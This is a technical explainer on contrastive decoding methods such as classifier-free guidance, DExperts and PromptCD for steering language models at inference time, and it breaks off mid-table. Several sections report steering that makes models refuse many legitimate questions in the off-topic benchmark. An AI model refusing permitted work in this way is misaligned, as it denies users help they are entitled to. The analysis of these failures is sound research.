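# Contrastive decoding as a way to enforce language model behaviour

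## How a model picks words and what contrasting two distributions changes

Contrastive decoding is a family of methods for steering a language model while it writes, without changing its weights. Each method computes two sets of predictions for the next word, one closer to the desired behaviour than the other, and favours words that are more probable in the first set than in the second. The two sets may come from one model under two prompts or from two different models. Researchers have used these methods to make text less toxic, to keep a model to an instruction or a supplied document, and to improve its reasoning. Versions of the idea are called classifier-free guidance, contrastive decoding (in the narrow sense), expert and anti-expert mixing, and self-debiasing, and they all use much the same arithmetic.

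### From scores to words

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of them. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because the extra factor cancels in the division. Logits and log-probabilities differ only by such a constant, so papers on contrastive decoding use whichever is more convenient and get the same results.

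A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely one, while sampling draws one at random according to the tokens' probabilities. Systems that sample usually set a temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax. Values below 1 concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, and values above 1 spread it out. The system adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new logits for the next position. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that greedy decoding tends to produce repetitive text and can miss a good continuation that begins with a less likely word.

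Developers ordinarily change a model's output through fine-tuning or a system prompt. Fine-tuning trains the model further on selected examples, which alters its weights and takes data and computing power. A system prompt, the developer's standing instructions placed before the user's message, alters only the input. It takes almost no data or computing power, but the model may follow it weakly or stop following it. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) attributes part of this problem to the standard way of generating text, which doesn't distinguish the prompt from what the model has written since, so the model can follow the prompt less closely as the reply goes on. Contrastive decoding multiplies the effect that a prompt or fine-tuning already has on the model's predictions.

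### The general formula

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, gave a formula that covers most of the family:

steered logits = base logits + α × (positive logits − negative logits)

The base distribution is where the steering starts. The positive distribution is the one closer to the wanted behaviour, and the negative distribution is the one further from it. The contrast strength, α, sets how much of the difference goes in, and at α = 0 there is no steering at all. Since the softmax exponentiates the logits, adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities and subtracting them amounts to dividing. The same rule therefore reads, in probabilities:

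steered probability ∝ p_base × (p_positive / p_negative)^α

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to divide each product by the sum of all the products, which makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (2026) still uses this expression, with α as the exponent on the ratio.

In the product form, the rule multiplies a token's base score by the ratio of its positive to its negative probability, raised to the power α. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the base score stays the same, whatever α is. If the positive probability is three times the negative one, the score is multiplied by 3 at α = 1 and by 9 at α = 2. Liu and colleagues explain the intuition this way: a token ends up likely only if the base and positive distributions both favour it and the negative one does not. This holds for tokens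 of ordinary probability, but when the positive and negative distributions both put a token close to zero, the ratio can take almost any value. Several methods therefore add a plausibility mask, which bars tokens far less likely than the leading one.

Methods differ mainly in which distributions they use as the base, the positive and the negative. In classifier-free guidance (CFG), all three come from one model. The positive distribution, which is also the base, comes from the model with the prompt, and the negative one comes from the same model without the prompt or with a different one. Sanchez and colleagues write the rule differently. They start with the negative logits and add γ times the difference between the positive and negative logits, where γ is the guidance scale. Setting γ = 1 gives exactly the positive distribution and larger values go past it, so the two versions are equivalent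 when γ = 1 + α.

DExperts, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses three models. The base is a large general model. The expert is a model further trained on text with the wanted attribute, and the anti-expert is one further trained on text with the unwanted attribute. Both can be much smaller than the base. The formula can also include several experts and anti-experts, adding the logits of each expert and subtracting those of each anti-expert. When no expert is available, the base can replace it, and the rule becomes (1 + α) × base logits − α × anti-expert logits. This has the same form as CFG, but uses a second model instead of a second prompt.

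Contrastive decoding in the narrow sense began with Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*. They compared a large model with a small one from the same family and scored the tokens that passed a plausibility mask by the ratio alone, with no base term. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, restored the base term, using the large model as the base. They also showed that as α grows without limit, the base term stops mattering and the rule picks the token with the highest ratio, which is the 2022 rule.

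Self-debiasing fits the formula least well. In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) prompt the model to show an unwanted behaviour and look for tokens that this prompt makes more likely. They multiply the ordinary probability of each such token by a damping factor between 0 and 1, leave the other probabilities unchanged, and then renormalise.

| Method | Base | Positive | Negative | What acts on the base |
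|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | Same as positive | Model with the instruction | Same model without it, or with another prompt | Ratio to the power α, where γ = 1 + α |
| DExperts | A third model | Expert | Anti-expert | Ratio to the power α |
| Contrastive decoding, 2022 version | None | Large model | Small model | Only the ratio counts |
| Contrastive decoding, 2023 version | Same as positive | Large model | Small model | Ratio to the power α |
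| Self-debiasing | Model with its ordinary prompt | Same as base | Same model, prompted to misbehave | Damping factor, never above 1 |

Subtracting one list of logits from another makes sense only if both lists refer to the same tokens, which limits the models that can be paired. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) avoids this limit by converting token predictions to byte predictions, so that a pair of small models from one family can steer a larger model from another.

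### A worked example

Suppose a system prompt tells an assistant to decline requests for legal advice, and a user asks whether to sign a lease. The first word of the reply matters because "Sorry" usually opens a refusal and "Sure" usually opens an answer. For simplicity, suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens. With the instruction, the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.30. Under a default prompt that does not mention legal advice, it gives "Sorry" 0.05. The instruction makes "Sorry" six times as likely, but "Sure" is still more likely than "Sorry".

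| Token | With the instruction | Default prompt | Ratio | Steered, α = 1 | Steered, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6.00 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Sure | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| The | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.03 | under 0.01 |

Here the instructed distribution is both the base and the positive distribution, as in CFG. At α = 1, each token's score is its instructed probability times its ratio: 0.30 × 6 = 1.80 for "Sorry", 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45 for "Sure", and about 0.07 for "The". The scores add up to roughly 2.32, so the probability of "Sorry" is 1.80 / 2.32, or about 78%. At α = 2, the ratio is squared, and the probability of "Sorry" rises to about 97%.

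The ratio for "Sorry" is eight times the ratio for "Sure", so each unit of α multiplies the odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" by eight. The odds are 1 to 2 without steering, 4 to 1 at α = 1, and 32 to 1 at α = 2. The two tokens tie at α = 1/3, where a greedy decoder would switch from "Sure" to "Sorry". A small change in α around this value can therefore change the reply, and further increases quickly make "Sure" unlikely.

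Lowering the temperature favours the token that is already most likely. Halving it squares the instructed probabilities and rescales them to sum to 100%, which raises "Sure" from 60% to 78% and lowers "Sorry" from 30% to 20%. The contrast instead favours tokens that the instruction made more likely, even if they ranked second.

Self-debiasing gives a third result on the same numbers. Treat the first column as the ordinary distribution and the second as the one from a prompt for bad behaviour. The damping factor is e^(−λ × rise), where the rise is the increase in a token's probability under the bad prompt and λ is a constant that sets the strength of the damping. With λ = 10, a value Schick and colleagues tested, "Sure" rises by 0.20 and keeps about 14% of its score, while "The" rises by 0.05 and keeps about 61%. After renormalising, "Sorry" has a probability of 68%, "Sure" 18% and "The" 14%.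 "The" loses less than "Sure" despite having the worst ratio of the three tokens, because the rule uses the difference between probabilities, not their ratio. If a token is very unlikely under both prompts, that difference is tiny, so the rule barely changes the token's score.

The steered distribution extrapolates from the default prompt's predictions through the instructed prompt's and beyond, which is how "Sorry" reached a 97% chance that no prompt in the example produced. This is an improvement if the developer wanted a refusal and the model underweighted the instruction. But 30% might also have been a fair figure for a borderline request that the instruction was never meant to cover, in which case steering pushes the behaviour further than anyone intended (over-amplification). The arithmetic is the same in both cases. The contrast also can't add an effect that the prompt lacks. If an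 instruction leaves the predictions unchanged, the ratio is 1 for every token and no value of α will help. If it moves them the wrong way, increasing α moves them further in that direction.

### Where the methods came from

Multiplying models' probabilities goes back to *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002). The usual way to combine probabilistic models was to average them, but an average can never be sharper than the sharpest model in it. Hinton multiplied their probabilities and renormalised, so that each model, or "expert", could enforce one constraint without having to handle the others. For sentences, one expert might ensure that tenses agree and another that subject and verb agree in number. Hinton also noted that an expert's output can be any positive number, not just a probability. This allows dividing by a model as well as multiplying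 by one, as contrastive methods do.

An early use of such a division in text generation was to make chatbots less dull. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) proposed a maximum mutual information objective to stop dialogue systems from answering everything with "I don't know". The ratio doesn't favour a reply that is likely whatever the user wrote. Li and colleagues point out that contrastive decoding becomes this objective if the same model supplies both distributions and the negative copy sees only part of the context. *Coherence boosting* (2021) similarly mixed one model's predictions from longer and shorter contexts to give distant text more weight.

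The name "classifier-free guidance" comes from image generation. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many small steps. An earlier technique, classifier guidance, steered each step with a separate image classifier that had to be trained on noisy images. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) replaced the classifier by training one network to work both with and without a label, dropping the label at random during training. They combined its two outputs as (1 + α) × labelled − α × unlabelled. Raising α gave better individual images but less variety among them. Sanchez and colleagues, who applied the method to text, observe that a language model needs no such special training because it can already predict the next token with or without a given prefix.

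Ho and Salimans also interpreted the ratio. By Bayes' rule, p_positive / p_negative measures how strongly an output indicates the labelled condition, so the generative model contains an implicit classifier. In the lease example, "Sorry" is six times as likely with the instruction as without it. Someone who saw only that word, and thought beforehand that the two prompts were equally probable, should believe there is a six in seven chance that the instruction was present. Steering then favours the words that are the strongest evidence of the instruction. Ho and Salimans conceded that a generative model inverted with Bayes' rule need not make a good classifier, and that the combined output of real networks is in general not the gradient of any classifier.

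Text researchers had meanwhile arrived at the Bayesian version independently. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) trained a small model to write under opposite labels, such as positive and negative sentiment, and computed the probability that each candidate token belonged to the wanted label. They then multiplied a larger model's predictions by a power of that probability. DExperts and self-debiasing followed in 2021, contrastive decoding in 2022, and CFG for text in 2023.

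### What the difference contains

Krause and colleagues contrasted two labels instead of generating text directly under the wanted one because their sentiment model, trained on film reviews, tended to turn other prompts into film reviews when used by itself. Words like "cinematic" were likely under both labels, so they cancelled in the ratio, leaving mostly sentiment. Liu and colleagues relied on the same effect when they trained their non-toxic expert on the same kind of online comments as the toxic anti-expert. The expert was there more to match the anti-expert in everything except toxicity than to exemplify good conduct.

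Contrasting two distributions cancels only what they share. Every other difference remains, wanted or not, and α multiplies all of it. Li and colleagues warn that a small model has learned a good deal of grammar and common sense, so subtracting its predictions indiscriminately penalises those too. Contrasting two prompts has the same problem. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, looked at methods that make a model answer from a supplied passage by contrasting the full prompt with the bare question. Removing the passage also changes the directive that tells the model to use it, so the contrast mixes the effects of both. When they replaced each part separately in six models, the passage moved the predictions by a median of 22 times as much as the directive. A developer who turned up α to strengthen the directive would therefore mostly have strengthened the effect of the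 passage.

In some cases the difference has a clearer meaning. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) treats the log of the ratio between a model's token probabilities and those of its reference model as an implicit reward, which measures how much more likely the first model is than the second to pick each token. If the two differ only by a round of training on human preferences, the ratio shows what that training changed. Proxy-tuning takes the difference between a small model's logits after and before fine-tuning and adds it to the logits of a large untuned model. This assumes that fine-tuning would have moved the large model in much the same direction. In both cases the difference includes every habit the training instilled, not only the one the developer wanted. Every method in the family therefore raises the question of when the difference between two distributions matches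 the desired behaviour.

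## Contrasting two prompts in one model

Classifier-free guidance (CFG) takes both distributions from one model, so a developer only has to write a different prompt to get a different behaviour. But the result depends on the negative prompt as well as the instruction.

### Two passes over the same reply

To generate a reply with CFG, the software prepares one input with the instruction and the user's message, and a copy that omits the instruction or replaces it with a negative prompt. The model processes both inputs, and the software combines the two sets of logits with the CFG formula. It picks one token from the result, adds it to both inputs, and repeats the process for the next token.

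The model therefore never writes a separate reply to the second input. *PromptCD* (Bi, Ge and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the model continued each input with the token it would have chosen for that input alone, the two replies would soon become different sentences, and subtracting one set of predictions from the other would be meaningless.

Using the same partial reply in both inputs also limits where the contrast has an effect. In the lease example, once both inputs contain "Sorry", the model will probably refuse under the default prompt too, because sentences that begin with "Sorry" usually continue as refusals. The two sets of predictions then nearly agree, so the subtraction changes little. Most of the steering happens at the few tokens where more than one kind of reply is still likely.

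### The model as its own classifier

Sanchez and colleagues derive the formula from a goal. The reply should be likely as text, and it should also be strong evidence of the prompt that produced it:

P_steered(text) ∝ P(text) × P(prompt | text)^γ

P(text) is the probability of the text with no prompt, and P(prompt | text) is the probability that this prompt came before it. The guidance scale γ sets how much the second factor counts. Estimating that factor seems to require a separate classifier, but Bayes' rule expresses it in quantities that the language model already computes:

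P(prompt | text) = P(text | prompt) × P(prompt) / P(text)

P(prompt) is the same for every candidate text, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Substituting the rest into the first formula gives:

P_steered(text) ∝ P(text | prompt)^γ / P(text)^(γ − 1)

With γ = 1 + α, this equals P(text | prompt) × [P(text | prompt) / P(text)]^α, which is the general formula with the prompted distribution as its base.

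A model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Applying the same expression to each token, given the reply so far, gives the CFG rule.

Applying the formula token by token only approximates applying it to whole texts. The formula for texts rescales once, over all possible texts, while a decoder rescales at every position. The decoder can favour a token for the evidence it carries, but not for the evidence it would make possible ten words later.

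With a negative prompt, P(text | negative prompt) replaces P(text), so the ratio measures how much more likely the text is under the wanted prompt than under the negative prompt. The choice of negative prompt therefore determines what the implicit classifier has to tell apart.

### The first human study

Early open chatbots often ignored changes to their system prompts. In 2023 Sanchez and colleagues tried to fix this in one of them, GPT4All-J, using CFG. The negative prompt was the default system prompt, which asked for "an appropriate response". The positive prompt changed only a word or two, asking for "a sad response", for example, so the two prompts differed in little except the requested tone.

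The team wrote 25 system prompts and 46 user messages and sampled 1,740 combinations. For each, the chatbot wrote one reply without guidance and one at a guidance scale γ drawn at random from 1 to 6. Volunteers saw both replies without knowing which was which, and judged which followed the system prompt better and which followed the user's message better. 71 people cast 611 votes. Guided replies did best on following the system prompt at γ = 3 (α = 2), where they won 75% of votes. At that setting the two kinds of reply were about even on relevance to the user's message, with 52% of votes for the guided ones, but relevance fell from γ = 4 onward.

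If the votes were spread evenly, each scale received about 100, which gives a standard error of roughly five percentage points. The 75% is well above chance, but the exact position of the peak is less certain. The study also dealt largely with tone, which is easy to exaggerate without making a reply useless. In one example at γ = 5, the chatbot had to give an enthusiastic answer to a question about Cambridge Analytica, the firm that used Facebook data for political targeting. The guided reply began "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!" and exaggerated the facts as well as the tone, describing the affair as "essentially hacking people's brains".

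In text generation, CFG is still mostly a research method. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that it is not widely used in systems that run large language models.

### When a prompt moves the logits but not the answer

*Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) applied the same operation to documents. Its method, context-aware decoding, contrasts a question accompanied by a document with the question alone. In one example, LLaMA was given a text stating that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answered "Two" when asked how many times Argentina had won, in part because its training data predated the third win. The contrast penalises "Two", which is likely without the document, and favours the answer that the document supports.

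Shi and colleagues used α = 0.5 for summaries and α = 1 for questions where the document contradicts the model's training. On NQ-Swap, a test that replaces the correct name in a passage with a different one, LLaMA-30B gave the passage's answer 9.6% of the time without the contrast and 37.7% with it. Larger models gained more, which suggests that they relied more on memorised facts. In 2025, He and colleagues proposed context steering, which applies the same operation to background information to personalise replies and lets the user set the strength.

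Bi and colleagues studied how a passage can shift a model's predictions without changing its answer. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat passages with false statements, such as that the official language of France is English, and instructed it to follow them. At the first token where the passage's answer differed from the memorised one, they recorded the logits of both answers with and without the passage. When the question was about the official language of Marcellin Champagnat's country, the passage raised the logit of "English" from 12.2 to 17.1 and lowered that of "French" from 19.3 to 17.6. This closed more than nine tenths of the gap, but greedy decoding still produced "French" because its logit was higher.

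Bi and colleagues call such cases stubborn knowledge, and argue that the prompt often affects the logits without changing the answer. We can use their figures to calculate roughly how much contrast each case needs. If the negative prompt is the question without the passage, the passage's answer overtakes the memorised one once α exceeds the remaining gap between them divided by the shift that the passage caused.

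| Passage's answer and memorised answer | Remaining gap in logits | Shift caused by the passage | α needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, French | 0.52 | 6.54 | 0.08 |
| Australia, Europe | 4.64 | 9.02 | 0.51 |
| Arabic, Spanish | 1.29 | 0.71 | 1.83 |

The first two cases fit the claim well, since the passage had a large effect, but not large enough. In the third, the passage had hardly any effect, so the contrast would have to amplify a weak signal along with any other differences between the two inputs. The table also shows that a single α can't suit every question, since the third case needs a value more than twenty times as high as the first.

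PromptCD contrasts two opposite instructions. For questions about a passage, the positive prompt asks for an answer based on the passage and the negative prompt asks for one based on the model's own knowledge. Bi and colleagues wrote similar pairs for truthfulness and safety, and added a plausibility mask. They subtract only a fraction of the log-probabilities under the negative prompt. With greedy decoding, their standard fraction of 0.5 selects the same tokens as α = 1.

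PromptCD's gains look large compared with the unprompted model, but smaller compared with a well-worded prompt. On a version of Natural Questions with altered passages, Llama-2-7B gave the passage's answer 43% of the time by default, 75% with a prompt that presents the passage as someone's opinion, and 76% with PromptCD. The better of two prompts slightly outperformed PromptCD on Llama-3-8B (74% to 73%), but PromptCD led by 13 points on Mistral-7B and 8 points on Qwen-2.5-7B. PromptCD more consistently suppressed the memorised answer, which appeared in 6% of Llama-2's replies with PromptCD and 15% with the opinion prompt.

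On SafeEdit, a set of adversarial requests for harmful content, the share of safe replies rose from 12% to 95% for Llama-3-8B and from 10% to 39% for Mistral-7B. The baselines were each model without a safety prompt and methods that edit its weights. These comparisons don't separate the effect of the contrast from the effect of adding a safety instruction alone, and they don't measure how often the models refuse harmless requests.

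Bi and colleagues also tried weaker and stronger contrasts on Llama-2, equivalent to α = 0.25 and α = 4, but α = 1 scored best on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The mask was essential. With it, about 78% of Llama-2's replies contained either the memorised answer or the passage's, the same as without steering. Removing the mask cut this to 31%, and the remaining replies contained neither answer. For the other three models, removing it lowered the share by 27 to 42 percentage points.

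### Amplifying a system prompt

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test on system prompts in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*. They argue that training for helpfulness gives models a strong tendency to answer like a knowledgeable assistant. When they told a model to play a six-year-old and asked for the melting point of iron, it gave the exact figure, 1,538 degrees Celsius. Their method is CFG with a default system prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant", as the negative prompt. They tested five open models with at most 32 billion parameters on five benchmarks, at α = 0, 1 and 2.

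The table gives the results on four of the benchmarks. Each cell lists the results for the three values of α in order. The two student columns come from a single benchmark.

| Model | Strict accuracy on IFEval, % | Maths accuracy as a strong student, % | Maths accuracy as a weak student, % | Steerability from one persona statement | Error in reading level, school grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
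| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.8 / 65.0 / 60.3 | 91.0 / 89.5 / 83.0 | 88.0 / 46.5 / 30.0 | 0.60 / 0.71 / 0.73 | 2.80 / 2.23 / 2.10 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 66.9 / 68.0 / 61.0 | 92.5 / 90.0 / 75.5 | 91.0 / 31.5 / 11.0 | 0.69 / 0.76 / 0.80 | 3.36 / 2.09 / 1.78 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 68.3 / 70.4 / 65.6 | 95.0 / 96.5 / 83.0 | 94.5 / 44.5 / 21.5 | 0.76 / 0.80 / 0.83 | 2.74 / 2.39 / 2.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8 / 80.3 / 76.7 | 83.5 / 75.5 / 65.5 | 43.0 / 12.5 / 12.5 | 0.76 / 0.82 / 0.87 | 1.66 / 1.46 / 1.39 |
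| Olmo-3.1-32B | 78.9 / 81.5 / 73.9 | 89.0 / 88.0 / 81.5 | 19.0 / 13.0 / 10.5 | 0.83 / 0.88 / 0.91 | 3.13 / 2.70 / 2.55 |

IFEval consists of instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or writing at least 300 words. Dong and colleagues moved these constraints into the system prompt, which by itself made almost no difference. At α = 1, all five models followed the constraints more accurately. At α = 2, every model did worse than at α = 1, and four of the five did worse than with no steering. Dong and colleagues report an average gain of 5.2 points at α = 1, but the gains in their table average 3.1 points, and Llama's 8.5-point gain makes up more than half of the five models' combined gain.

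The gain also depended on the wording of the constraints. On Qwen-2.5-7B, five versions of the system prompt with the same meaning had accuracies ranging from 56.8% to 63.8% without steering, and from 65.0% to 68.6% at α = 1. The version that had been worst became the best, gaining nearly 12 points, while the version in the main results gained only 1.2. The contrast seems to have helped the weaker wordings and added little to the strongest.

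In *SyRuP*, Kim, Kang and Kim (2026) found a higher optimal contrast strength on a different kind of test. They contrasted detailed system prompts with a neutral placeholder on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, and a second model graded the replies from 1 to 5. The average grade rose from 3.25 without steering to 3.68 at α = 2, then fell slightly at α = 3. The method could choose only among the model's ten most likely tokens, which may partly explain why a stronger contrast worked. Adding a small trained component that scores each token against the system prompt raised the grade to 3.95, so the contrast alone had not achieved all the possible improvement.

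Averages like these combine prompts that respond very differently to guidance. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) examined CFG on 13 groups of 200 prompts each in LLaDA-Instruct, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text over many steps instead of writing from left to right. In every group, some prompts succeeded without guidance, some needed it, some failed because of it, and some failed either way.

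### Personas overshoot their targets

Steering had large but imprecise effects on the persona benchmarks. Without it, Qwen-2.5-14B solved 91% of grade-school maths problems even when the system prompt told it to act as a student who struggles with maths. With steering at α = 2, it solved 11%. But accuracy also fell, from 92.5% to 75.5%, when the prompt described a highly proficient student. All five models lost accuracy in the proficient role at α = 2, by 7.5 to 18 points.

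If the contrast had amplified proficiency, the strong student should have done at least as well as before, but it did worse. The Bayesian reading suggests this happened because a default assistant also gets most of these problems right, so a correct answer is little evidence of the strong-student prompt. The two prompts more likely differ in manner, and α multiplies that difference. The strong student's decline also makes the weak student's results harder to interpret, since some of the weak student's fall at α = 2 may come from general damage to the model's reasoning rather than better imitation of a struggling student.

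In the reading-level test, the models had to write as people aged 6, 12, 18 or 25, and Dong and colleagues compared the school grade of each text with the grade expected for that age. Steering reduced the average error for every model, by almost half in Qwen-2.5-14B but by only about 10% in Qwen-2.5-32B. It could still miss the target for a particular age, because the contrast between the prompts doesn't specify how far to shift the text. With a detailed prompt for an 18-year-old high school student, Qwen-2.5-7B wrote at grade 12.1 without steering, very close to the target of 12, but at grade 8.7 with α = 1 and 8.4 with α = 2. For the six-year-old, steering lowered the same model's text from grade 6.7 to 5.2, still far above the target of 2.

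The fourth test, Prompt-Steering, puts statements about a persona's personality, politics, ethics or attitude to risk in the system prompt and scores how far they shift the model's answers to related questions. With one statement, steering at α = 2 raised scores by 0.07 to 0.13. Dong and colleagues suggest that steering lets one statement have the same effect as several, but in every model, one statement at α = 2 scored lower than five statements without steering.

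They advise starting with α between 0.5 and 1, and going higher only for behaviour that conflicts with being a helpful assistant. The IFEval results support the starting range. Whether the advice on higher values is right depends on how many side effects a developer can accept, and their fifth benchmark shows this most clearly.

### Refusing off-topic questions

OffTopicEval gives a model a specialised role, such as medical assistant, in each of 21 fields. The model should answer questions within its field and refuse all others, including adversarial ones written to trick it into answering. Dong and colleagues first used a default system prompt as the negative prompt, then one that described the fault they wanted to remove, along the lines of "You are an overly helpful assistant that answers every question regardless of your role". Each cell in the table below gives the percentages of legitimate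 questions accepted, ordinary off-topic questions refused, and adversarial off-topic questions refused, in that order.

| Model | No steering | Default prompt, α = 1 | Default prompt, α = 2 | Explicit negative prompt, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 / 65.5 / 35.1 | 36.5 / 76.2 / 43.8 | 25.1 / 86.0 / 62.2 | 78.4 / 53.4 / 26.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 88.8 / 33.1 / 44.7 | 83.8 / 46.5 / 56.5 | 75.0 / 59.2 / 67.3 | 93.8 / 50.4 / 34.7 |
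| Qwen-2.5-32B | 90.4 / 51.9 / 17.7 | 79.9 / 61.3 / 36.9 | 73.1 / 78.6 / 43.2 | 93.6 / 67.0 / 14.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.9 / 17.9 / 1.4 | 72.5 / 60.6 / 15.4 | 43.9 / 80.7 / 30.4 | 96.2 / 62.8 / 4.8 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 80.3 / 50.3 / 13.5 | 66.0 / 75.5 / 22.5 | 61.0 / 77.2 / 29.9 | 94.4 / 54.6 / 12.7 |

With the default prompt on the negative side, Llama at α = 2 refused 80.7% of ordinary off-topic questions, up from 17.9%, and accepted 43.9% of legitimate ones, down from 98.9%. Acceptance fell in all five models in Dong and colleagues' table, although they write that it "remains stable or even increases" as α grows. Later in the paper, they acknowledge that this version often works by refusing too much.

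The results on adversarial questions confirm that the steering mostly made Llama refuse more questions of every kind. At α = 2, it refused 56% of legitimate questions but only 30% of adversarial ones. A model that had become better at recognising off-topic requests would have refused a larger share of the adversarial questions than of the legitimate ones.

Contrasting two prompts can make a rare refusal likely. Suppose that a legitimate question has a 5% chance of being refused under the role prompt and a 0.1% chance under the default prompt, a ratio of 50. At α = 1, the score for refusing is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, while the score for answering is about 0.90, so the chance of a refusal rises from 5% to 73%. A refusal is strong evidence of a restrictive role whatever the question is, because a general assistant almost never refuses an innocent one.

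The explicit negative prompt avoided this drop in acceptance. With it, Llama at α = 3 refused 62.8% of ordinary off-topic questions, about the same as with the default prompt at α = 1, while acceptance stayed at 96.2% instead of falling to 72.5%. This result matches the paper's headline gain of 45 percentage points in refusals. In the other four models, acceptance rose above its starting level.

The explicit prompt did badly on adversarial questions. Llama refused 4.8% of them, and the other four models refused fewer than they had without steering. Dong and colleagues nevertheless present adversarial questions as a particular strength of this version. The explicit prompt probably failed because a well-disguised question looks legitimate to the model under either prompt, which leaves no difference for α to amplify. The default prompt had led models to refuse more of them only because it raised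 refusals on all kinds of questions.

The better version depends on the use. Dong and colleagues combine acceptance and refusals into a single score. The default prompt's best setting scores higher than the explicit prompt's for Qwen-2.5-14B, Qwen-2.5-32B and Olmo. A public helpdesk that refuses a quarter of its legitimate questions might still prefer the explicit prompt.

### Choosing the negative prompt

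The effect of a negative prompt is hard to predict from its wording. Subtracting a prompt for excessive helpfulness led four of the five models to accept more legitimate questions, although it might be expected to make them less willing to answer. They accepted more still as α rose from 1 to 3. The arithmetic of the method implies that the "overly helpful" prompt made refusals of legitimate questions more likely than the role prompt did, at least at the tokens that decided the reply. A developer would have had to test legitimate questions as well as off-topic ones to discover this.

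An opposite instruction is a good starting point for the negative prompt. *Instructive Decoding* (Kim, Kim et al., 2023) tested various altered instructions as the negative prompt, from ones with random words inserted to one that asked for the opposite. The opposite instruction consistently gave the largest gains across models and tasks.

Lee and colleagues help explain this with tests on two kinds of passage, ordinary ones that state the true answer and counterfactual ones that state a false one. They wanted the model to follow both. Context-aware decoding uses the bare question as the negative prompt. At α = 1, it improved results on counterfactual passages by an average of 7.8 points across six models but lowered results on ordinary ones by 2.1 points. Doubling α increased that drop to 7.7 points.

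One of their examples shows where the errors come from. A passage states that the United States won Olympic hockey gold in 1960 and 1980, and the question asks for the year. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "1960" without steering, but with the contrast it replied that the answer was "not provided". The model was already likely to answer "1960" without the passage, so that answer is only weak evidence that a passage was there, whereas replying "not provided" makes sense only if there is a passage.

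Lee and colleagues then kept the passage in both inputs and reversed only the directive, so that the negative prompt instructed the model to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge. At α = 2, this gained 5.8 points on counterfactual passages and lost none on ordinary ones. The contrast steers the model mainly when the passage conflicts with what it has memorised, because otherwise both directives lead to the same answer and the contrast nearly vanishes.

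Combining this contrast with a second one, in which the negative input contains an unrelated passage, gained 7.2 points on counterfactual passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones. The directive contrast had a strength of 1.0 and the passage contrast had a strength of 0.5. A single negative prompt that changed both the directive and the passage did about as well on counterfactual passages but lost the improvement on ordinary ones.

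The same approach worked for an instruction without a passage. In the MemoTrap test, the model must end a well-known saying with an unusual word, such as "early" after "Better late than". Without steering, the six models did this 66.0% of the time. Deleting the instruction from the negative input raised the figure to 69.1%. Keeping the instruction but requesting a different ending raised it to 72.0%, and requesting the familiar ending raised it to 72.7%. When only the requested word changes, the two inputs differ only in which ending they request, whereas deleting the instruction removes the request entirely.

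Developers can inspect a pair of prompts before relying on it. Sanchez and colleagues suggest ranking the whole vocabulary at each step by the difference between the two sets of log-probabilities. When they compared the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France" with no prompt, words such as "dragons" and "Cathedral" ranked near the top, and "Queensland" and "1913" near the bottom. The top ranks also included fragments like "ukong", which have no obvious connection with the prompt. The ranking doesn't reflect how likely each token is, so a developer should check the plausible tokens first.

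## Contrasting two trained models

If no prompt changes a model's behaviour enough for a contrast to work, a developer can train two models to behave differently and use the difference between them instead.

### Experts and anti-experts

In the DExperts experiments of 2021, Liu and colleagues tried to stop GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, from continuing harmless prompts with toxic text. They further trained two copies of GPT-2 on comments from a public collection of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. One copy, the anti-expert, was trained on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the raters had marked as toxic. The other, the expert, was trained on about 1.4 million comments that no rater had marked as toxic. GPT-2 Large was the base model and stayed unchanged.

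At each step, the software keeps only the base model's most likely tokens, enough to cover 90% of its probability, and then adds α times the difference between the expert's and the anti-expert's logits to their logits. Because the filtering happens first, the two trained models can reorder the remaining tokens but can't restore any that were removed.

In the main test, Liu and colleagues set α = 2 and generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts. An automatic classifier scored every continuation, and they reported the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic. They measured fluency by perplexity under the larger GPT-2 XL, which is higher when the text is less predictable to that model.

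| System | Chance of at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| Expert used by itself | 0.464 | 40.6 |
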